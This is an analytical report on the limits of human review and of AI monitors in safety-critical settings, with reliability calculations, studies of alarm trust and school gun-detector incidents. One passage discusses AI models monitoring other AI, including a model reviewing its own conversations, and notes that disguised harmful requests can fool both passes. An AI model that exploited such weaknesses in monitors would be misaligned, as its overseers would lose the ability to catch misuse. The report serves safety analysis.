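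Poland's job centres show how weak standing can discourage public servants from overruling software. From 2014, software scored unemployed people's answers to questions and sorted them into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, wrote for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The reasons he gave were lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Only the last concerns how good the results were, and clerks could hold that belief without checking the results, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the software was usually right. The government decided to scrap the system in 2019.

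In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before the agency may use the algorithm.

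Green's first conclusion is too broad if it covers every setting. The West Point cadets, for example, seldom switched to the AI's wrong answer. His demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency can easily put a right to refuse in writing, and the Polish clerks had such a right.

### Two checkers, the same hard cases

The figure of one wrong dose in 400 came from multiplying 5% by 5%, which is valid only if the nurse's errors are independent of the model's. Suppose instead that out of 1,000 doses, 900 are easy and 100 are hard, perhaps because the patient has failing kidneys and has just started on steroids. The model gets every easy dose right and half of the hard ones wrong, so it makes 50 errors, an error rate of 5%. When the nurse judges doses, she also gets every easy one right and half of the hard ones wrong.

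If the nurse's errors were independent of the model's, she would miss about 2.5 of the model's 50 wrong doses. But all 50 are in hard cases, where she is wrong half the time, so she misses 25. Her check stops half of the model's errors instead of 95%, although neither she nor the model has become less accurate. If both rely on the same faulty glucose sensor, she may stop none.

People and models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) mentions that both may draw on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. For example, a doctor and a model that learned from the same textbooks will share the textbooks' mistakes.

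An AI adviser can also strengthen a mistake that its user is already likely to make. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People tend to overlook how rare a disease is, so they diagnose dengue too often. One version of the AI also diagnosed dengue too often, because the researchers had trained it on too many dengue cases. The two biases reinforced each other, while a version trained on balanced data helped to correct the human bias. The study was small, and its participants weren't doctors.

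Merely seeing an AI's advice also makes a person's judgement less independent. Campagner and colleagues treat independence as an idealised baseline in which the person and the AI each answer without access to the other's answer, and most advisory software doesn't meet that condition.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how far human and AI errors overlap. The researchers gave more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions on subjects from science to spotting deception. The model got 68.9% right, while the public's answers, combined by majority vote, were right 49.9% of the time.

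The model got 31.1% of the questions wrong. The public answered about 29% of those correctly, or 8.9% of all the questions. If the errors had been independent, the public would have answered about half of those correctly. The overlap in errors varied between tests. In one of the deception tests, people were better at noticing manipulation and the model was better at noticing technical threats.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its top two answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, on those it got wrong. People tended to settle on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was correct.

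Xu and colleagues describe the result as overreliance, which is a little harsh because the help didn't make people worse on the questions that the model got wrong. But most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's good answers, and little if any came from their catching its bad ones. The comparison used only 122 questions and included no specialists, who might do better in their own field.

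### Are pairs more accurate than the better of the two?

Human review makes an AI's answers more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared human-AI pairs with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and measured the gap in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be combined. On average, the pairs did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

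The average combines different results that matter for choosing between an AI that advises and one that acts. Pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Pairs also gained when the task was to create something, such as a piece of writing, but lost accuracy when it was to make a decision, which includes choosing an insulin dose.

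Most of the AI in those experiments was older and simpler than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction, a possible sign that pairs were catching up. The same three researchers' October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as language models, and almost entirely new studies. In those studies, pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but still did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

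AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a review of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues, which similarly found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that a clinician and an AI together did better than either alone less often than expected.

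"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, because a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better. A hospital with no AI can look at the gain over people working alone, which is substantial, but one deciding whether its software should advise or act has to compare doctors using the software with the software alone.

All these figures measure performance rather than harm. A nurse who lowers the pair's accuracy may still save a life by stopping the largest errors, and the meta-analyses can't show how often this happens.

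Campagner and colleagues examined seven medical cases and described a "dominance trap", in which a model is so much better than its users that they stop correcting it. Following the model is sensible in most cases, but users also stop making the few corrections worth making.

### What else a person adds

Some human-AI pairs do perform better than either the person or the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly. Working with GPT-4o, now an old model, raised their performance by an average of 24 percentage points, and the pairs also did better than GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes this to people drawing useful answers out of the model and checking them for errors instead of passively adopting them. *AutoAnalysis* also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but cautions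 that other differences between the experiments could explain this.

So the right arrangement can make advice more useful than it is on average. But a nurse who only decides whether to program the dose a model recommends has no separate part of the task, and she can't question the model about its reasons.

Another reply is that somebody has to be accountable, so a person is worth having even if they add no accuracy. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* argues that an AI can enforce rules and keep records but "cannot bear responsibility". This is a good reason to keep people involved, because a patient's family can ask a doctor why she chose a dose, and a hospital can retrain her or stop her practising.

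But doctors are mostly held accountable after the patient has been hurt. Accountability prevents harm only if it makes the doctor check more carefully, which she can't do without enough time and information. If she lacks them, holding her responsible is the misplaced blame that Elish described. It could even make another accident more likely if the hospital disciplines her and leaves the software unchanged.

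### Whether advice deserves a low-risk label

Nobody has counted how often each premise fails in real workplaces. On present evidence, independence probably fails most often. Time and standing vary between workplaces, and a manager can improve both. But telling a nurse to be careful does not make the nurse's errors independent of the model's, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people everywhere, and software that shows its answer first influences the person checking it.

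A person who catches only some of a model's errors still provides some protection. The nurse who stopped 25 of the model's 50 errors roughly halved the number of patients who got a wrong dose, provided that she changed few correct doses to wrong ones. Advice is therefore often safer than action by the same model, but someone has to measure how much safer. An advisory system deserves a low-risk label if the worst outcome is minor, or if tests show that its intended users reject nearly all deliberately wrong advice, but not just because its product description calls it "advisory".

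Calling a system "advisory" can itself cause harm if it leads a hospital to leave out other safeguards. Suppose one hospital lets a model set the dose on a pump and, because that seems dangerous, installs an interlock that blocks any dose above 10 units. A second hospital uses the same model only for advice and installs no interlock, because it relies on the nurse to catch bad doses. If the model outputs 14 units, the interlock blocks the dose at the first hospital. At the second, the patient gets all 14 units if the nurse accepts the advice.

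## AI that monitors: failures that stay hidden until needed

Hospitals and factories keep monitors for years, and a monitor can stop working long before anyone needs it. Monitoring can still look like the safest job for an AI model, because a monitor's mistake doesn't matter until somebody else makes one.

Suppose the insulin model checks the doses that nurses enter on a ward. In March, a software update cuts the link between the model and the pumps, so no alert can sound. The pumps look the same as before, and nobody gets hurt as long as the nurses enter sensible doses. In September, a nurse types 40 instead of 4, and the patient gets 40 units. The broken link is a *hidden failure*, a fault in a protective function that has no effect, and so goes unnoticed, until a demand occurs, in this case the nurse's typing error.

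If the model had been setting the pumps, the same fault would have stopped them from receiving new commands, the patients' glucose would have risen within hours, and somebody would probably have called an engineer that day. A failed controller tends to do harm sooner than a failed monitor, but people also find and repair it sooner.

### Which faults stay hidden

Some faults in a monitor are obvious, but others stay hidden. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the example of a sensor that watches for high pressure in a vessel. If the sensor's cable breaks, the control room gets an alarm. If the tube between the sensor and the vessel gets plugged, the sensor can no longer measure the pressure, but no alarm sounds. This second fault can go unnoticed for months or years, until somebody tests the sensor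 or the pressure rises.

AI monitors can have both kinds of fault. If the program crashes, it stops sending the signal it normally sends every minute, and a simple timer can raise an alarm. But if a data feed freezes and the program keeps running on yesterday's data, it still sends the signal, so the timer raises no alarm.

Reducing false alarms is usually good, but it makes a failed monitor harder to notice because long silences become normal. Nurses who hear three alerts a shift will probably wonder about a silent week. If a monitor is so accurate that it sounds only once a year, nobody will question six silent months.

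### Two ways to measure reliability

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes functions by how often people need them. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, describe three modes:

- **Low demand:** demands come no more than about once a year. Chemical plants are a typical case. One system runs production, and a separate safety system responds if the first one fails or a fire breaks out.
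- **High demand:** demands come more than once a year.
- **Continuous:** the function is always at work. Railway signalling is an example, because trains depend on the signals and switches all day.

In low-demand mode, engineers want to know how likely the function is to be out of order when a demand arrives. In the other two modes, a failure may lead to an accident almost directly, so they count dangerous failures per hour. The standard sets four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest:

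| Integrity level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: one dangerous failure per |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |

A function that fails more than once in ten demands doesn't even reach level 1. Under the standard, no one can claim better figures than the top of level 4, however good the equipment.

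The two columns roughly agree at one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails once in ten demands would fail about once in ten years, or 88,000 hours, which is close to the 100,000 hours at the bottom of level 1.

### How testing limits a hidden failure

Since nobody notices a hidden failure, engineers look for it with regular tests. Suppose a device breaks at a constant rate, written λ, and engineers test it every τ hours. Right after a test, they know that it works. The chance that it has broken *t* hours later is

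1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.

This chance rises in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. A demand could come at any time in between, so the figure that matters is the average, which is half the maximum:

average probability of failure on demand = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

A device that fails at a rate of 0.00001 times per hour breaks about once in 11 years. If it is tested every year, or every 8,760 hours, its average chance of being broken is 0.00001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.044. (The exact calculation gives 0.043.) Equivalently, the device breaks on average halfway between two tests, so it is out of order for six months in every 11 years or so, which is about 4.4% of the time.

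The number of hazardous events per year is the number of demands per year multiplied by the probability that the device fails to respond to a demand. With one demand every two years, that is 0.5 × 0.044, or about 0.022 per year. This amounts to one hazardous event in about 46 years, compared with one every two years without the device.

If engineers test the device every month, both numbers fall by a factor of twelve. The probability of failure on demand drops to about 0.0037, and the rate of hazardous events to about one in 550 years. This would move the device from the level 1 band to the level 2 band with no change to its parts.

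The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that testing does no damage, neither of which is quite true. In *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) apply the formula to a safety valve and its sensor on a gas flare. With two demands a year and a strict safety target, it requires about 36 tests a year, and with 20 demands it requires about 359. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it would wear out the equipment. Software doesn't wear out, so a hospital could check an AI monitor every hour, but testing the valve or pump it controls that often could wear out the hardware.

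The multiplication also gives the wrong answer when demands are frequent. At 20 demands a year, it gives nearly one accident a year for a device that breaks only once in 11 years. In practice, people would presumably notice the first time the device failed to respond, and repair it. That is why the standard uses failures per hour instead when demands are continuous. A dose checker for a whole hospital, where someone mistypes a dose every week, would be a high-demand function, but the same checker on a small ward might not be.

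### Why frequent tests don't cure misses

The formula describes a device that worked at its last test and may have broken since, but an AI model can miss events it should detect even when nothing has broken.

A sepsis monitor that has learned to rely on a fast heart rate may miss sepsis in patients who take beta blockers, a common group of heart drugs that slow the heart. If the hospital's monthly test uses a patient with a racing heart, the monitor passes every month even though the flaw is always present.

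Engineers call this a *systematic failure*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of the TR 5469 report, defines it as a failure with a definite cause that people can eliminate only by changing how they design, make or operate the system. For the sepsis monitor, the change would probably be retraining it on more patients who take beta blockers.

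It makes sense to say that a monitor misses 5% of demands, even though the same input always produces the same mistake. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that probability still applies because chance determines when an input that causes a mistake turns up.

The chapter also argues that this 5% is a different quantity from the one in the standard's low-demand column, which measures how much of the time a function is unavailable. A program that runs and gives the wrong answer is still available, so a sepsis monitor that missed half of all cases could score zero on that measure, the best possible score. A note in the standard does warn that tests can't detect some failures and that engineers have to count these separately. Slides from NTNU show that a Norwegian method called PDS has a term for such failures.

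Adding the two kinds of failure together gives a better idea of what testing can do. Suppose the device from the earlier example is an AI monitor that also misses 5% of demands when it is working:

| | Tested yearly | Tested monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Broken when the demand comes | 0.044 | 0.004 |
| Working, but misses | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Total probability of failure | 0.092 | 0.053 |

Twelve times as many tests cut the total by less than half. Even hourly tests couldn't bring it below 0.05.

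A 5% miss rate falls numerically within level 1, the weakest band, but the monitor would not necessarily qualify for that level, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and develop a safety system. The true miss rate may also be higher than 5%, because developers usually measure it on the data they have, and data on emergencies is scarce. ISO/IEC's draft warns that a learned model may overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions, which are the conditions a monitor is meant to detect.

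Real use provides very little evidence about a low-demand monitor. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of demands, testers would have to see it catch about 300 in a row. At one demand every two years, that would take 600 years, so most of the evidence has to come from test cases made up or collected elsewhere. If the developers retrain the model, the old results may no longer apply. The chapter on IEC 61508 treats changed software as a new item rather than a repaired one.

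### One cause, two failures

Engineers can compensate for an unreliable monitor by adding another. If each device has a 0.044 probability of failure on demand and both are tested on the same day, the probability that both fail is (λτ)² ÷ 3, or about 0.0026, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. This is 17 times lower than the probability for one device. Multiplying the two individual probabilities gives about 0.0019, which is too low because both devices are most likely to be broken at the same time, shortly before the next test.

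The bigger problem is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats two safeguards at once. Lightning might destroy both devices, or a technician might calibrate both wrongly. Engineers often estimate this with the beta factor, the share of a device's failures that also affect the other device. Lundteigen gives 1% to 10% as the typical range for dangerous hidden failures. At 10%, the probability that both devices fail rises from 0.0026 to about 0.0064, and shared causes account for about two-thirds of it. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that shared causes can account for about 87% of the failure probability in a system of three sensors, two of which must work.

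Engineers can choose a beta factor with a checklist that gives points for differences between the devices and for precautions against shared causes of failure. Separate cables earn 5 points, and sensors that work on different physical principles earn 10. A design with more points gets a lower beta factor. The typical values come from equipment such as pressure sensors and valves, and there is little reason to expect them to hold for two AI models. Two models trained on the same hospital's records could easily share far more than 10% of their misses.

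A monitor can also share a cause of failure with the system it monitors. This is worse because the same fault creates the demand on the monitor and disables it. Suppose a glucose sensor reads much too high. The model that controls the pump will set too high a dose of insulin, and a monitoring model that reads the same sensor will not flag the dose. The monitor's probability of failure on that demand is close to 1, however low its average probability of failure is.

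Lundteigen and Rausand therefore recommend the average only for a safety function that works independently of the control system. In the earlier example, yearly testing and one demand every two years gave 0.022 hazardous events a year, or one in 46 years. If one demand in ten comes from a fault that also disables the monitor, the rate rises to about 0.07 a year, or one in 14 years. More frequent testing would not prevent the extra events, because the monitor works until the shared fault occurs.

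The controller and the monitor may share a sensor, or use different sensors that send their readings through one server. They may have learned from the same training data. They may also be versions of one base model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular jobs. In that case, they may have the same blind spots even if everything else about them is different.

AI companies now use AI to monitor other AI. Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. One of the company's monitoring methods uses the same model as both monitor and monitored, which is the most extreme form of sharing. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, ask Claude to judge the safety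 of each conversation right after it responds. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

A user who disguises a harmful request well enough to fool Claude might fool it again when it reviews the conversation. The published percentages don't show how often this happens, because they compare Claude with another classifier that could have missed the same conversations. But the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't found, so a monitor can be useful without being fully independent. Anthropic uses it as an additional layer, which is sensible because the monitor shares so much with the system it monitors.

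### Which should guard which?

Engineers who want to use AI in a plant can often either let it run the equipment, with a simple conventional device as a safeguard, or have it watch for trouble while a conventional controller runs the equipment.

Lundteigen and Rausand use the example of a storage tank. A control system fills it, and a separate safety system with its own level sensor and valve shuts off the flow if the tank gets too full. Suppose an AI controls the filling and nearly overfills the tank once a year, and a float switch closes the safety valve. Now suppose a conventional controller nearly overfills the tank once every two years, and the safety system is an AI that misses 5% of demands. Engineers test both safety systems monthly, and both break at the rate used earlier.

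| | AI fills, float switch guards | Conventional controller fills, AI guards |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Guard's probability of failure on demand | 0.0037 | 0.053 |
| Overflows | One in about 270 years | One in about 37 years |

The first arrangement is about seven times safer, although its controller makes twice as many mistakes. The numbers are invented, and the float switch has the advantage of no blind spots, but the comparison helps explain why engineers usually prefer to guard an AI with a simple device rather than use an AI to guard a simple system.

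A float switch has one function, and a technician can test nearly all of it by lifting the float. Engineers also have decades of failure records for such parts. ISO/IEC's draft says that the behavior of machine-learning functions is difficult to explain and their performance is difficult to guarantee. It also says that some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety systems.

Designers can often arrange for a simple guard to fail safely. If a valve needs power to stay open, a power cut closes it. They can't do the same for an AI monitor's misses, because nothing in the system detects them.

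People also learn about a controller's mistakes sooner than a monitor's. If the AI fills the tank badly, the float switch trips, the operators see it, and somebody can correct the software before there is an accident. If the AI is the monitor, people may not find out what it fails to detect until the tank overflows.

But a guard can also cause harm by stopping the process. Lundteigen and Rausand mention that when a railway signalling system trips for no reason, staff have to control the trains by hand for a while and might let two trains onto the same stretch of track. An AI filter that often stops a process by mistake, or an oversensitive float switch, could cause accidents of this kind.

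The main objection to simple guards is that many dangers are too complex for them to handle. An interlock that blocks insulin doses above 10 units will stop a mistaken dose of 40, but it will also block 12 units for a patient who needs them and allow 9 for a patient who needs 4. No simple device can detect sepsis, or a child about to run into the road. For dangers like these, the realistic alternative to an AI monitor may be no monitor, and then catching 95% of them is a large improvement, provided that people don't drop other precautions because of it.

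Engineers can also combine a fixed limit with an AI monitor. A hospital could keep its limit of 10 units and add an AI that questions unusual doses below it. ISO/IEC's draft puts such an AI at usage level C, outside the safety function, if the AI clearly reduces risk further and the risk would be acceptable even if the AI failed. The hospital would have to show that the ward is safe enough with the AI monitor switched off.

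## How alarms and silence change what people do

A monitor that only raises alerts doesn't protect patients unless somebody responds. Nurses learn from experience how seriously to take an alert, and they may find that most alerts are wrong even when the monitor is accurate.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the insulin doses nurses enter is dangerously wrong. An AI monitor raises an alert for 99% of the wrong doses (its *sensitivity*) and for 5% of the good ones (its *false-alarm rate*). Out of 100,000 doses:

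- 100 are wrong. The monitor catches 99 of them and misses one.
- 99,900 are right. The monitor raises a false alarm for 4,995 of them.

The nurses get 5,094 alerts, of which 99 are real, so about 98% of the alerts are false. Yet the monitor classifies 95% of all doses correctly, and only one of the 94,906 doses it doesn't flag is wrong. A nurse would have good reason to doubt the alerts and trust the silence.

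Most alerts are false because wrong doses are rare. If 1 dose in 10 were wrong, 69% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. A developer who tests a monitor on cases where half the doses are wrong will therefore see a much smaller share of false alerts than ward staff will.

A monitor of this kind usually scores each dose on how suspicious it looks and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. The table shows the same monitor at three thresholds, assuming the scores of good doses and wrong doses follow bell curves of equal width.

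| Threshold | Wrong doses caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 4,995 | 98% |
| Medium | 81 | 100 | 55% |
| High | 60 | 10 | 14% |

The low threshold is best if nurses check every alert. If each check takes 30 seconds, checking all 5,094 takes about 42 hours, which is little time for stopping 99 dangerous doses. But if nurses have seen so many false alerts that they dismiss nine in ten without looking, the low threshold stops only about 10 dangerous doses. The high threshold would stop 60 if they checked every alert.

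Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that designers typically choose a low alarm threshold because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. They add that in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions, well over half of the alarms may be false.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* means taking no action because it is silent. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance should ideally depend only on how often the alarms are right, and reliance only on how often the silence is right. A nurse who has heard many false alarms but knows of no problems that the alarm missed should respond more slowly to alarms but still trust the silence.

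People don't quite behave like this. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge's reading left a permitted range, which took some mental arithmetic to work out.

Some students had no help with the gauge. Others had an aid that sounded an alarm when it detected a failure, and they knew whether to expect false alarms, misses or neither. Each student did 80 scored trials, half of them with a real failure. The two faulty aids were each right in 60% of trials, but one gave false alarms and the other missed failures.

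| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (matching trials) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a real one as those with the perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid at all. They eventually acted on 93% of the correct alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge first. But they also acted on 35% of the false alarms, so their checking was far from perfect.

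False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alarm, they were worse at controlling the ball than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge.

Misses, on the other hand, affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid, but they watched the gauge more closely and caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed. This shouldn't reassure a hospital, because a nurse whose monitor misses one wrong dose in 100,000 doesn't have the reasons to check that these students had. Their aid missed four failures out of five, they knew it would miss some, and the screen showed them after every trial whether they had been right.

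To explain why false alarms make people distrust silence, Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred grids of numbers for the digit 3. They saw a red or green signal before each grid and learned after each answer whether it was correct.

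The effect was still one-sided. When red signals were right 95% of the time, students relied on the green ones. When red signals were right only 75% of the time, the students showed no sign of relying on the green ones, although these were 90% accurate in both cases. Changing the accuracy of the green signals had no significant effect on how students responded to the red ones. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so that any doubt about the system makes them check for themselves. (The students would have scored higher if they had simply followed the signals.)

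Some evidence also favours a low threshold. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a steering task and a display of nearby aircraft, with an alert for possible collisions that was right about three-quarters of the time. Misses and false alarms were equally common for one group of 12, while another 12 got four false alarms for every miss. The second group was much better at detecting collisions and steered better, though it responded more slowly in some conditions. The researchers couldn't fully explain why its detection was so much better.

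These results may be compatible, because the alerts weren't equally trustworthy. About 70% of the alerts were real for the second group of pilots, compared with 56% for the students whose aid gave false alarms. A designer can probably accept some extra false alarms to avoid misses as long as most alerts are real. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to very rare events. About half of the cases were real in all of these experiments, so none of them comes close to the insulin monitor's 2%.

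### How software leads people to overlook things

Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists were supposed to use the marks only as a reminder to look. If they had already decided to recall a woman for more tests, a lack of marks wasn't supposed to change their minds. Used this way, the software could help a radiologist find a cancer but could never cause one to be missed.

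The software prevented some radiologists' errors on some cases and caused other radiologists to make errors. Earlier studies had looked at average results and found the software either helpful or neutral. Alberdi and colleagues propose three ways such a tool could lead people to make errors of omission.

People search less when software alerts them to problems. If the software marks most cancers, an unmarked area is probably healthy, and a radiologist with many images to read may look at it only briefly. False marks make this worse because dismissing them leaves less time for the rest of the image.

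People can also treat silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. In this case, the radiologist does see a suspicious spot and intends to recall the woman, but then decides it must be harmless because the software hasn't marked it.

Third, people may raise their own threshold for acting without a prompt. A screening programme can recall only so many women. If the software's marks lead radiologists to recall more women, the radiologists may compensate by requiring stronger signs before they recall anyone for an unmarked spot. A radiologist would then send home a woman with an unmarked, borderline sign of cancer whom the same radiologist would have recalled before the hospital bought the software. The radiologist may not notice the change, and may still be finding more cancers overall.

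The most important finding by Alberdi and colleagues is that the software can mislead people even while they distrust it. Nor do people have to be lazy for these effects to occur. Some of the evidence comes from cancers that were hard to detect. When an image is ambiguous and people have no better evidence, they may depend on a tool they consider unreliable.

Distrust can cause a miss even when the software is right. If a correct mark appears among several obviously false ones, a radiologist may dismiss them all.

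Warning staff not to trust a monitor is therefore unlikely to prevent all of these errors. A hospital could instead require radiologists to record a decision before they see the software's marks. That might keep them searching properly, but it would add to their workload. A radiologist could also still record "no recall" for a borderline case and wait to see whether the software marked it. Alberdi and colleagues present their three explanations as conjectures and don't estimate how many errors each causes, so a hospital would have to find out which matters most for its own staff.

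### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Gun detectors in schools have an extreme base-rate problem because hardly anyone who walks past a school camera is carrying a gun. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, which searches security camera footage for firearms. The Banner reports that, according to the state's inspector general for education, staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023 and fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

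On 20 October 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and his friends waited for a ride home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
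| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county and several officials in November 2026. They allege that officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

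The reviewers recognised the false alarm within about two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived. But the alert had gone to 15 people, including the principal, who received it as a text message, opened the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which the inspector general found someone could overlook while zooming in on a phone. The principal noticed it only after talking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

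Baltimore County Public Schools intended only its trained reviewers to decide whether to call the police, and sent alerts to other staff just to keep them informed. This design relied on those staff not acting on the alerts, but a principal who receives a picture of a possible gunman seems unlikely to do nothing.

The principal acted on this alert even though so few alerts require the police. Whether people act on an alert depends on the stakes as well as on how likely it is to be real. Even if that chance is small, a principal who ignores an alert risks children's lives, while a needless police call seems to do little harm. In this case, the call did harm the students. The software had flagged only a possible gun, but the police were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, which left out the uncertainty.

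The students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures to verify alerts and communicate cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that another school, Hempfield Area High School, switched off a different system, Wi-AI, after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Switching it off stopped the false alarms, but it also meant the system could no longer detect a real gun.

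### A miss at Antioch High School

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, the same product, Omnilert, failed to detect a real gun in a school shooting. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria and then killed himself.

Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that, according to the school district, the system was "not activated by his weapon" because of where the gunman was in relation to the cameras. Omnilert said in a statement to WPLN News that the district had installed its software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that was pointing at a different part of the room. That camera later triggered alerts for the guns of police officers who came to help. Omnilert therefore insists that its system did not malfunction.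 Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman wounded, is suing the company.

Omnilert may well be right that its software worked, but the lack of an alarm was still a miss, because it makes no difference to the people in a building whether the software failed or the camera was facing the wrong way. The lack of an alarm showed, at most, that about one camera in four had no gun in view, but people could easily take it to mean that there was no gun.

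There is no evidence that anyone at Antioch took it that way or was less careful because of the system, so Antioch is an example of a miss but not necessarily of an error of omission. Detecting the gun might not have helped much. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told Musa that attackers usually hide a gun until very shortly before they use it, which leaves almost no time to step in. The company's chief executive said the software usually starts an emergency response in under 20 seconds.

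### A monitor for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. They are mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have about three years of training and see patients on their own. Its monitor, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes as they type. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning pops up for a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

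*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adjusted these signals. In early tests, the tool gave too many red warnings about details missing from patients' histories, so Penda made it more lenient. The first version also had no green tick, so clinicians couldn't tell whether silence meant that their notes were fine or that the software hadn't finished, and they kept waiting after each entry in case a warning appeared. The tick also shows that the tool is running, which helps clinicians notice a failure they might otherwise miss.

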